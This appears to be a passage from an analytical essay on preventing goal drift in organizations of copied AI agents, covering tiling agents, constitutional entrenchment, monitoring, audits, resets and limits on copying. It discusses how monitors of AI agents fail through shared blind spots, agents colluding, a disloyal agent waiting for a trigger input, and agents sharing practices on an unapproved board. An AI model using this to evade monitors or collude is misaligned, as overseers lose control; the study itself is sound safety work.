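A stored judge stays as capable as it was when the founders saved it, while the agents whose plans it reviews may keep improving. The founders may eventually want a more capable judge, and they would then have to trust it to follow a constitution that it could probably find ways around.

Researchers study a general form of this as the tiling problem. *Seeking Collaborators* describes it as the question of when an agent that can modify itself or its successor will preserve certain properties, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. A set of properties "tiles" if self-modification is guaranteed to preserve it when both the predecessor and the successor have it.

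*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a difficulty for agents that rely on proof. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system, T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will find proofs that the agent can't. So it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe in T really is safe. To get one, the agent would have to prove in T that proofs in T are reliable.

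A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents an agent from proving that a successor using the same formal system will prove only true statements. If a system T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to reason with less than the one before, while founders want upgrades to do the reverse.

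The obstacle depends on the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents do preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results showing that agents do so if they maximize expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

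One of their assumptions concerns how well an agent knows what its future self will consider best. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of undated research notes, an error in this knowledge carries over into the result at the same size. That is encouraging for a single upgrade, but small losses could add up over hundreds of upgrades. According to the notes, the error will also be a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. The theory is still far from a guarantee for a real organization.

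Goal stability by definition solves much of this problem, but not all of it, because a constitutional rule is usually a means to a goal. A successor that shares the founders' goal may conclude that a rule now gets in the way. It may be right, but the foundation's agents also had good arguments for moving to the towns. A successor has reason to obey the rule against its own judgment if it suspects that it learned from misleading records, or if other agents would respond to a breach. Otherwise the rule stays entrenched only until a capable agent finds a convincing argument for an exception.

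### How long human constitutions last

National constitutions are the best evidence on how entrenched rules hold up in practice, and most of them don't last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) was the first comprehensive study of the subject. According to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but a summary of the work from the University of Illinois's Cline Center puts the figure at nineteen. Only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted 100 years, according to The Local.

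Some causes of a constitution's demise are outside its designers' control. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, treats ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions. But design also matters, and the conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* identifies three features that can help: flexibility, specificity (the level of detail) and inclusion, which covers how much of the population has a say.

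In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton report that constitutions tend to last longer if they have a relatively low threshold for amendment and if courts can review laws against them. They argue that people are forced to replace a constitution that can't adjust. This finding counts against trying to preserve a purpose by making it hard to change. The US Constitution is a famous exception, since it is brief and very hard to amend but has lasted much longer than their model predicts.

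These are correlations, and they concern the survival of documents. A document can survive because people keep changing its contents, which might be what the founders wanted to prevent. Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from the country until parliament removed the ban in 1851. The constitution survived and improved by abandoning something its founders had chosen to include. The study is therefore good evidence that rigid constitutions break, but weak evidence that flexible ones keep their founders' purposes.

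Germany's Basic Law can be amended, except for a protected core. Legislators have amended it more than sixty times, and the core has stayed in place. One country's experience can't establish that the protection caused this stability. Article 146 also provides for the Basic Law to lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the old core.

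Several of these causes of failure would be weaker or absent among goal-stable agents with a shared goal. An executive would have no ambition of its own. New generations with different values would not replace the founders. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that many coups succeed because essential supporters, such as the army, join in or stand aside, and an institution could remove that risk by filling those roles with agents that share its goal.

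External pressure would remain. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Even unanimous agreement among the members does not protect a constitution from a stronger rival, or from one whose methods they have to copy to survive.

It also matters a great deal that the agents share a goal. If the constitution is a compromise between lineages with different fixed goals, a lineage that becomes much stronger has a reason to renegotiate it, even though its own goal has not changed. Agents whose final goal is their own survival could be as ambitious as any human president.

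### Do constitutional limits guarantee stability?

Vallier makes the strongest theoretical claim for constitutions. He models lineages of agents that decide how many copies of themselves to run and gain resources when they earn a high return on computing power. He concludes that giving agents good goals will fail under this competition, and that lasting alignment requires constitutional limits on how agents may modify themselves and their rules. His argument supports entrenchment as a safeguard against drift less than it appears to.

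A proof-checking program has verified two of Vallier's seven "laws" completely, and the others on the assumption of standard results. The problem is what his terms mean. Vallier counts a system as stable when the average return, or a weighted sum of such averages, keeps rising toward a peak, and the foundation meets that standard while it drifts. In the two-template example, average growth per round rises from 2.5 percent to about 4.6 percent over 50 rounds, while the offices devote less of their work to the founding purpose. Vallier accepts that goals can drift inside his limits, and claims only that the system will stay governable.

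His impossibility theorem also depends heavily on its definitions. It concerns systems that can reach any state from any other through some series of modifications. Such a system can reach an unstable state by definition, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, and agents that want to keep their goals have a reason to avoid such states. The theorem that well-aligned agents die out assumes that aligned behavior earns a lower payoff and that selection favors only higher payoffs. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the theorem's relevance depends on how often they hold.

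Vallier also offers a formula for the right amount of entrenchment, measured in "protection bits":

*p*\* = (1/λ) log(cost of capture / cost of maladaptation).

Capture means that somebody takes over the constitution, maladaptation means that it fails to keep up with events, and λ is the rate at which the environment changes. His example assumes that capture is ten times as harmful as maladaptation and that AI capabilities double every two years, which gives λ ≈ 0.35 per year and about 6.6 bits. If we measure time in months instead, λ is about 0.029 and the formula gives about 80 bits. Because the result depends on the unit of time, the formula can't be used to decide how large a majority to require.

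Two of his qualitative points are sound. First, entrenchment should be stronger where capture would be worse than failing to adapt, and weaker where the world changes quickly. Second, constitutions are subject to selection, since those that attract more agents spread. A constitution that its own members cannot subvert could still lose agents to one with less burdensome rules.

### Locking in mistakes

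The main objection to entrenchment is that it also preserves the founders' mistakes. If Norway's founders had made their ban on Jews unamendable, later Norwegians would have had to choose between keeping it and breaking their constitution. The stored-judge procedure has an extreme version of the same problem. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution that put enough weight on preventing drift could avoid any argument that unsettles its judges, and could even halt philosophical or technological progress to keep new dilemmas from arising. It might then protect incoherent values for as long as nobody examined them.

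Founders with stable goals have less to fear from this in one respect, because they won't come to regret their final goal. But they can still be wrong about facts and means, or define the goal with concepts that don't fit the world well. For example, the foundation's founders might have used the word "sick" in their goal before anyone knew that healthy people could carry the parasite.

The usual reply is to entrench procedures, such as who decides, what evidence they must hear and how they may revise a rule, without fixing what they will decide. A collective can also entrench things gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and commit to particular values only as it became confident in them. Some stability may even be necessary for learning, since a collective that somebody could capture next year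 cannot securely reflect on its values.

The reply is mostly right, but procedures also contain conclusions, because a rule about who may vote or which evidence the judges see will favor some outcomes over others. Mistakes in such rules are especially hard to fix, since the collective has to use the faulty procedure to correct them. This is a reason to entrench few procedures and to prefer ones that are easy to check, such as a voting rule that would win a vote held under that same rule.

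The foundation might entrench a yearly survey of sickness across the whole region, conducted by agents who don't work for any office, and require its panel to judge every reorganization by the survey's results. A vaccination campaign would pass this test, but the town template would fail it, provided that the surveyors reach the villages and "sick" still means what the founders meant.

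## Mutual monitoring, testing and resets

The yearly survey helps only if somebody carries it out and acts on the results. Monitors do this by looking for offices that have already changed and correcting them. They can catch kinds of drift that the founders never thought to forbid.

### What monitors have to find

Proposals for monitoring digital agents often focus on loyalty. Shulman, for example, suggests putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly, until their loyalties are clear. The foundation's agents would pass every such test after fifty reorganizations, because their goals never changed. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which individually well-aligned agents settle into collusion when they interact, and audits of single agents don't detect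 it.

The foundation's monitors therefore have to examine the offices more than the agents. They need to know which template each office uses, where its patients come from, and what instructions a fresh copy gets from its notes and manuals. The notes are easy to overlook, but a misleading record led the customer-service agent astray in the simulation by Shao and colleagues.

Monitors also need a baseline for each office. The previous version is the easiest to use, but it allows slow drift. Suppose monitors accept any reorganization that cuts an office's village work by no more than 2 percent. After fifty reorganizations, the office could be doing only 36 percent of its original village work without failing a check. Comparison with the original template would catch this, but it would also flag a switch to vaccination campaigns. Only a comparison with the office's purpose, through the regional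 survey or a stored judge, can tell the two changes apart, and it costs the most. The foundation could check every office against the original template and use the comparison with purpose only for those that have moved far from it.

Even a perfect inspection of every office can miss the drift if only the mix of offices changes, as in the two-template example. An inspector has to compare a map of all the clinics with a map of the disease to notice that they no longer match. So at least one monitor needs information from the whole region, and some of it has to come from outside the offices, since their records cover only the patients who reached them.

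### Supervision, tests and resets

Because experience can change an agent, *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution trying to prevent drift should give less power to agents that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to agents that have changed little. Some agents still have to learn enough to do the work, so the paper proposes layers of supervision in which fresher copies check more experienced ones. For instance, a researcher might study a topic for months while copies that have spent much less time on it approve each new insight or design. These supervisors can't judge the value of everything the researcher does, but they may be able to stop anything catastrophic.

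Review by a fresh copy protects better against sabotage than against organizational drift. Nothing the foundation did was catastrophic. A fresh copy asked to approve one more clinic in a town with many sick people would probably say yes, and it might be right. To catch drift, it has to review a long run of decisions together, which requires learning a good deal about the organization and makes its perspective less fresh.

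Testing can show what an office would do in rare situations. Testers can simulate a crisis, or a case in which an agent ought to report a colleague, far more often than either happens in normal work. The foundation could go further and copy a whole office, with its files and permissions, into a simulated region where illness is rising in the villages but the towns offer more patients. If the copied office sends its staff to the towns, the testers have found the fault without having to question anyone's loyalty.

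*AGI and Lock-in* points out that testers can't produce every input. Some are too long to simulate easily. Others are hard to produce but easy to recognize, such as the factors of a particular very large number, and a disloyal agent could behave well until it saw one. The paper proposes supervising an agent whenever it meets such an input, and using tools that read its internal computations. Agents whose stable goals match the founders' have no reason to wait for such a signal. For them, input length is the bigger problem, because the foundation's drift developed over fifty reorganizations, and a test that covers two will show very little of it.

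A reset returns an agent to its saved state. Shulman imagines organizations that replace each copy after a short period of work, before its values have time to diverge. Frequent resets also make testing easier, since testers only have to cover inputs that fit within the agent's short working life. To reverse organizational drift, though, a reset has to restore the office's files, measures and permissions as well as its agents. Even then, the outside world stays as it was, so the office will still hold leases in town and have patients there who depend on it.

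Bostrom suggests an arrangement he calls a safety pact. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives a trusted party the power to undo the change if that party believes the agent wouldn't have approved of the result beforehand. A digital agent could give a copy of itself the authority to reverse the change within some interval. An organization could do the same before a reorganization by storing the old structure along with a few copies of the agents who ran it.

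The length of the interval affects both how easily a copy can detect drift and how hard the drift is to reverse. In the two-template example, the town share rises from 50 to 51.2 percent in the first round, so a copy that reviews one round will see almost no change. After 25 rounds the share would be 77 percent, but by then the old structure might be very hard to restore. Overlapping pacts, in which one copy reviews the last round and another the last 25, would help if both copies have the technical power to carry out a reversal and don't need permission from the offices they are reversing.

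### Majority votes and shared blind spots

A single monitor may miss a fault by chance, so an obvious improvement is to use several. Suppose each of five monitors misses a certain fault 10 percent of the time, and the foundation acts when a majority reports it. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least three monitors miss the fault is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

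or about 0.9 percent. If the five are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss the same faults, and the majority still misses 10 percent.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a shared blind spot hides 5 percent of faults from every monitor, and independent mistakes bring each monitor's miss rate up to 10 percent. A majority vote of five monitors then misses about 5.1 percent of faults, and a vote of a thousand would still miss 5 percent.

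The foundation could instead investigate whenever any one monitor objects. Five independent monitors would then miss only one fault in 100,000. But if each also wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound offices, 41 percent of sound offices will trigger at least one false alarm. That could be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look. This rule would still miss faults in the monitors' shared blind spot, since none of them would object.

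Independent misses matter even less when inspections repeat, because inspectors who overlook a town office in one round can catch it in the next. With the town template's 5 percent copying advantage, inspectors had to convert one town office in 21 per round to keep the template from spreading. If they missed 10 percent of the town offices they visited, they had to visit 5.3 percent of all offices each round, and if they missed half, 9.5 percent. But visiting every office every round will not help if all the inspectors believe the town template is fine.

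So it matters how often artificial agents share their errors, and researchers have measured this in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A monitor may therefore be most lenient toward the agents whose mistakes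 it is most likely to share.

Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

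*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. However many judges join the panel, this number never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine were worth about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, where independence would predict less than one such case, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91 percent of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and an independent one. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. That caveat would not explain the similar results elsewhere.

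The problem remains in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, so more independence didn't guarantee better decisions.

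All these studies compared different models. The foundation's monitors are copies of one agent, so they will probably share even more of their blind spots. The foundation could recruit monitors from another developer's lineage, but it would have to trust goals it knows less well than those of its own copies. A reasonable compromise would be to let monitors from other lineages raise alarms but let only the founders' own copies decide whether to change an office.

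### Who monitors the monitors

If offices need monitors because they can drift, the monitors may need monitors too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this old problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If each guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but the supply of guards is limited.

Hurwicz offers several ways to stop the chain. One is to find "intervenors", his term for people who sympathize with the rules and have the power to make lower-level guards behave. Another is to let voters remove corrupt supervisors, which makes the citizens whom the rules protect the top-level guards. He also describes a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough if watching produces honest behavior, but this is a demanding condition because the three could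 agree to split the treasure.

Agents that share the founders' goal are natural intervenors and have no reason to split the treasure. This removes most of the original puzzle, which is about motives. But three honest guards can still lose the treasure if none of them recognizes a thief. If the foundation's inspectors, their supervisors and the supervisors' supervisors all look at patient counts, every level will approve the move to the towns. The idea of voters may be more useful here. Villagers know that their clinic has closed, and if they had a right to demand a review, no copy of the agent would have to discover the closure for itself.

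Monitors who care about their own resources raise a different problem, because inspection takes effort and they may skip it if nobody can see whether they did it. David Rahman proposes a solution in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), a working paper published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he can skip the check. If she pays him for finding a mismatch, he can invent one. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting the money.

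The same scheme would work for an auditor of the foundation's offices. Suppose headquarters plants the records of a drifted office in one audit out of ten. It pays the auditor 10 units for reporting a planted fault, 1.11 units for clearing an office where it planted nothing, and zero for a wrong answer. An auditor that always reports a fault earns 10 units a tenth of the time, an average of 1 unit per audit. One that always clears the office earns 1.11 units nine-tenths of the time, which also averages 1. An auditor that inspects the records averages 2 units if there are no other faults to find, so inspecting is worthwhile if it costs less than 1 unit.

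Rahman is clear about what this depends on:

- The employer must be committed to paying as promised.
- The monitor must not learn which cases are tests, so the scheme fails if the worker and the monitor share what they know.
- The payments must be large when tests are rare. If headquarters plants a fault in one audit out of a hundred, the reward for finding it rises to 100 units.
- The person who sets the tests can't be the worker or the monitor, since either would then have reasons to cheat.

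The last condition means the chain still ends with somebody everyone else has to trust. Also, in the simple version of the deal, if a real thief robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting it. He will report it anyway, because he can't tell the thief's work from Ann's, but an employer who expects real faults would want to pay separately for reports of them.

Auditors that share the founders' goal don't need the payments, but planted faults still let them measure how much they miss, including what they all miss together. This works only for the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. An auditor might find every planted case of false records and still see nothing wrong with the town template.

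### Public rules and automatic penalties

Pierucci and colleagues combine monitoring with penalties in a framework that they also call Institutional AI. A public, machine-readable rulebook lists the possible standings of an agent, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. It also specifies what evidence moves an agent from one standing to another and how the agent can return to good standing. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' public conduct with the rules, and another, the Controller, applies the penalties. Neither program needs information about the agents' goals. A permanent log records every step.

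The penalties work by making violations unprofitable. If a violation brings a gain of Δπ, the system catches it with probability *p*, and the agent then loses S, it is enough that

*p*S ≥ Δπ.

A system that catches a quarter of violations therefore needs a penalty of at least four times the gain.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the framework in a companion paper whose title also begins *Institutional AI*. Two simulated firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two goods to produce. Each good's price fell as its output rose, so both firms could earn more if each left one good to the other. The researchers compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts contained a written ban on collusion, and firms under the full system of monitoring and penalties. They used three models in six pairings and ran each condition 90 times.

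| | No rules | Written ban only | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but this required frequent intervention. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs, and only nine runs had no action against a firm.

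This is good evidence that penalties can change the conduct of profit-seeking agents where written instructions fail, but weaker evidence that monitoring can protect an organization's purpose. The Oracle checked for firms that specialized in one good and for goods that one firm dominated, and the researchers measured collusion in nearly the same way. The firms learned to avoid a pattern that cost them money. If the foundation's rulebook used patient counts as evidence, the same system would fine the village offices.

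With a better measure, penalties could help even among agents that share a goal and don't need deterring. A fine leaves an office with less money to make new copies, so it directly affects selection. In the two-template example, a penalty that cut the number of a town office's successors by about 5 percent would cancel the town template's advantage.

### What a reset throws away

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Shulman's proposals in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that an organization that runs only brief copies of a single version may innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be worse at every task than a copy that specializes in it. He also expects that finding and removing differences in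 values could take a lot of effort, because values may not be stored in a small file separate from the rest of a mind.

Resets take up working time because each fresh copy has to catch up. If that takes an hour, an organization that resets its agents every ten hours loses a tenth of their time, and one that resets them every hundred hours loses a hundredth. Resets also lose any skill that the old copy couldn't put into a briefing, which is a harder problem.

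Organizations will respond by writing more down. Each copy can leave notes for the next, and good notes may save most of what it learned. But this moves the learning from the agents to the records, which a reset leaves unchanged. The takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues showed that such records can mislead whoever inherits them. If an organization resets its agents every hour and never checks their notes, almost all its capacity for change is in records it doesn't monitor. If it erases the notes as well, Hanson's objection applies in full.

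*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a middle course, in which the institution experiments to find the smallest change that gives a trusted agent a needed skill, tests the changed agent thoroughly, and then copies it. The foundation could treat its notes the same way, adding a new procedure to the shared manual only after testing it against the regional survey. This preserves learning that passes the tests but delays its adoption. It also creates a series of new saved states, so the testers should compare each one with the original as well as with its predecessor.

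The strength of Hanson's objection depends on the work. A copy that books clinic rooms can probably be reset every morning with little loss, but a copy that has spent two years learning which village leaders will help with a vaccination campaign would lose too much. The foundation would do better to keep that copy running under supervision.

### Whether resets and tests wrong the agents

If these agents have experiences or interests that matter morally, ending thousands of them a day could be a serious wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. It leaves open whether they would harm artificial minds, and notes that designers might be able to build agents that aren't harmed by them.

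Shulman gives some reasons why an agent might accept deletion. Some people think that a person survives as long as their psychology continues, so someone whose body is destroyed and exactly reconstructed elsewhere lives on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the person in this case survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. On the first view, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before may be no worse than forgetting an evening. An agent could also believe that deletion is death and accept it for the sake of its goal, as a soldier might.

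The comparison with a forgotten evening works only when the copy has run briefly. A copy that has worked in the villages for two years would lose relationships and knowledge that are missing from its saved state. Consent is also less reassuring than it looks, since the founders chose an agent that would agree. Still, an agent that cares only about reducing the disease has a much weaker complaint about deletion than one that wants above all to keep running. The founders would have to pressure the second agent into consenting or delete it without consent.

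The foundation could avoid much of the objection to deletion by pausing and storing old copies, which would also preserve their skills and their testimony about how the offices have changed. Storage doesn't answer the objection to testing. *AGI and Lock-in* describes tests for an emulated human that include highly stressful conversations, drugs and years in simulated environments. If the agents can suffer, any suffering caused by a staged crisis is real. The foundation therefore has a moral as well as a practical reason to concentrate its tests on records and procedures, which it can test repeatedly without running a mind that could be harmed.

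## Limits on copying successful structures

If one office in a thousand moves its work into town, the villages lose only a tenth of a percent of their clinics. The serious harm comes when the other 999 offices copy it. So besides forbidding new structures or looking for offices that have already changed, founders can let an office try a new structure and control how it spreads.

### How structures spread

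An organization can duplicate itself, as the foundation does when it opens an office with the staff, files and permissions of an existing one. Outsiders can imitate what they can see of it. A single practice can also pass between agents through shared texts and tools, without anyone copying an office. Founders control duplication, but they have little say over who imitates them, and perhaps nobody decides what spreads through a shared file.

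Human firms copy themselves poorly, and Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that this is why they hardly evolve. Much of a corporation's character comes from its top officers, who can't be copied. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, the effects of selection build up for only about four generations before they are lost. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so it can preserve a trait for millions of generations. Digital organizations can copy their officers along with everything else, so they would lack the accidental protection that poor copying gives human firms.

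Firms can still imitate each other, as one reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected. Another reader replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that firms can be slow to copy a method even when it works. Agents that could read a rival's manual in seconds would probably copy methods faster.

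Artificial agents already pass practices to each other through text. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes communities of agents running on the OpenClaw software, many of which settled on similar sets of memory files. These included "skill files", which are reusable procedures that agents install, refine and pass on. Shared default settings may explain part of the similarity. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a way to send messages and a shared text store whose contents decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns, but they developed methods for managing the store and a changing body of shared writing that nobody had designed. Developers may soon build such sharing on purpose. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a common repository where agents with different goals store records of their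 work and use each other's.

An August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents running separately had shared practices on an unapproved message board, with more than 50 taking part within hours (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) points out that no agent seems to have copied itself whole, but that later agents adopted an earlier agent's findings along with its mistaken belief about how their work would be scored.

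Chassang compares this kind of spread to the spread of plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, sometimes across species. Similarly, a foundation that checked every new office could still end up with town methods everywhere if its offices shared one manual.

### What happened when users copied by payoff

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated imitation among 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user's set-up was a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude. Collective assistants were told to put the group first, and Selfish ones to put their own user first. Before the simulation, the models wrote the assistants' strategies as computer programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

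The assistants played three games. In the public goods game, each player could keep some money or pay it into a fund that doubled it and divided the result equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that could collapse if too many of them took too much.

After four games, each user looked at one other randomly chosen user and either copied that user's set-up or kept their own. The chance of copying was 50 percent if both had done equally well, and only 73 percent even if the other user had the largest possible lead in payoffs. A few users also changed their model or attitude at random. The researchers ran the process for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table runs from 0 percent, the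 lowest total payoff possible, to 100 percent, the highest.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini alone accounted for 80 percent of users in the collective risk game and 65 percent in the public goods game, where welfare fell almost to the minimum. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to consist entirely of Collective assistants and could earn enough for other users to copy their members.

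The users in this simulation cared only about their own payoffs, and that attitude was part of what they copied. Agents with a shared goal would try to copy whatever raised the total, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. It does apply if they judge success office by office, as the foundation does with its patient count, because an office can raise its own count at the expense of the others. The outcome depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups were at greater risk throughout. The model also left out loyalty, barriers to switching and communication between assistants, all of which could slow or stop the decline.

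### Making copies exact

The most direct way to limit duplication is to compare each copy with the original before it runs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how a machine that builds copies of itself could do this with a checksum, a short number calculated from its instructions. If the number is wrong, construction stops or the system marks itself for disposal. A 32-bit checksum would miss only about one in four billion random changes.

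Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes a stronger method from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. Designers could encrypt a machine's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it. Ordinarily, a small error in a design produces a slightly different machine, occasionally a better one. With the right encryption, changing a single bit scrambles the whole design when the machine decodes it, leaving no slightly different versions for selection to act on. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes the further precaution of storing no instructions in the machine and broadcasting them to it in encrypted form. The foundation could imitate this by having every office load its procedures from headquarters each morning.

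These methods work well against random errors in the instructions, but some errors bypass the instructions. Yudkowsky compares them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. If a robot arm has a defect that causes the same defect in every arm it builds, the defect spreads even though the instructions stay correct. He expects such errors to make very little difference to how fast a machine replicates, which would leave selection almost nothing to act on. That seems reasonable for robot arms but less so for offices. Suppose a new office starts with a verified manual, and an established town office lends it a list of patients who all live in town. The manual has no errors, but the list affects both where the new office works and how many patients it treats.

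A larger problem is that exact copying preserves every existing variant. It makes a good starting template safer, but it also makes a bad one harder to get rid of, and it would not have slowed the town template at all. Yudkowsky himself lists accurate inheritance as one of the conditions for evolution to produce anything complex. Drift doesn't even need complexity. Another reader of his essay pointed out that a single step of selection can have dramatic results, for instance when one self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop copying.

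Bostrom argues that even exact copying would not be enough, because new variants also arise without copying errors. Agents may combine mental modules from different sources, with results that nobody predicted. They may also add new abilities, change as they grow, or pick up ideas from each other. In Chassang's simulation of farms run by AI agents, for example, each agent follows a short list of principles and revises it after every round as it learns. Because the list has limited room, useful notes about seeds can displace the commitment to share the harvest with people.

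Bostrom writes that preventing all such variants might require a society to ban individual experimentation and enhancement, as well as any social reorganization. He calls such a world "fossilized" and thinks it undesirable in itself. He would therefore use prevention only as a supplement, where it takes fairly few resources, is ethically acceptable and targets a clear harm.

He considers a society in which some agents would give up everything worthwhile in order to multiply, and he argues that the existing population already includes such people. Founders who share a goal don't have that problem, but the rest of his argument applies to them in full, since a frozen foundation couldn't adapt. They can, however, allow a new structure in one office without allowing it in all of them, so they don't have to choose between freezing everything and letting everything spread.

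### A structure that does its harm after ten years

Approval rules, trials, quotas, taxes and deliberate diversity all allow new structures but slow their spread. They are easiest to judge by considering a hard case, in which a structure doubles output but affects the organization's purpose only after ten years.

Suppose one of the foundation's offices signs ten-year contracts with employers in a nearby town to treat their workers. The money allows the office to cure twice as many people, including villagers, and even the regional survey shows less sickness. By the time the contracts expire, the office depends on them to pay its staff. The employers agree to renew only if the staff work in town full time, so the office closes its village clinics.

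If the foundation keeps 1,000 offices and copies them once a year in proportion to the people they cure, the odds that a given office uses the contract template double every year. A template that starts in one office will have spread to 506 after ten years, when the first contracts run out. About 300 of those offices will have adopted it in the last two years, so most of the evidence inside the foundation will still be favorable. Checksums and encryption don't prevent this, because every copy is exact.

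If a second office needed consent from the constitution's approval panel to use the contracts, the panel would see twice the cures and a better survey, and would probably approve. To recognize the risk, it would have to ask what happens when the contracts end. It could make this routine by requiring every proposal to state what the office will depend on in ten years and who could take that away. This requirement would reveal the problem with the contracts, but not a delayed harm of some other kind.

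A trial period judged by the regional survey as well as by output would reveal the town template's flaw within a year, but the contract template would pass the same trial for nine years. Testers can sometimes make a delayed effect appear sooner, for example by having a few trial offices sign two-year contracts, but they would first have to suspect that renewals are a problem.

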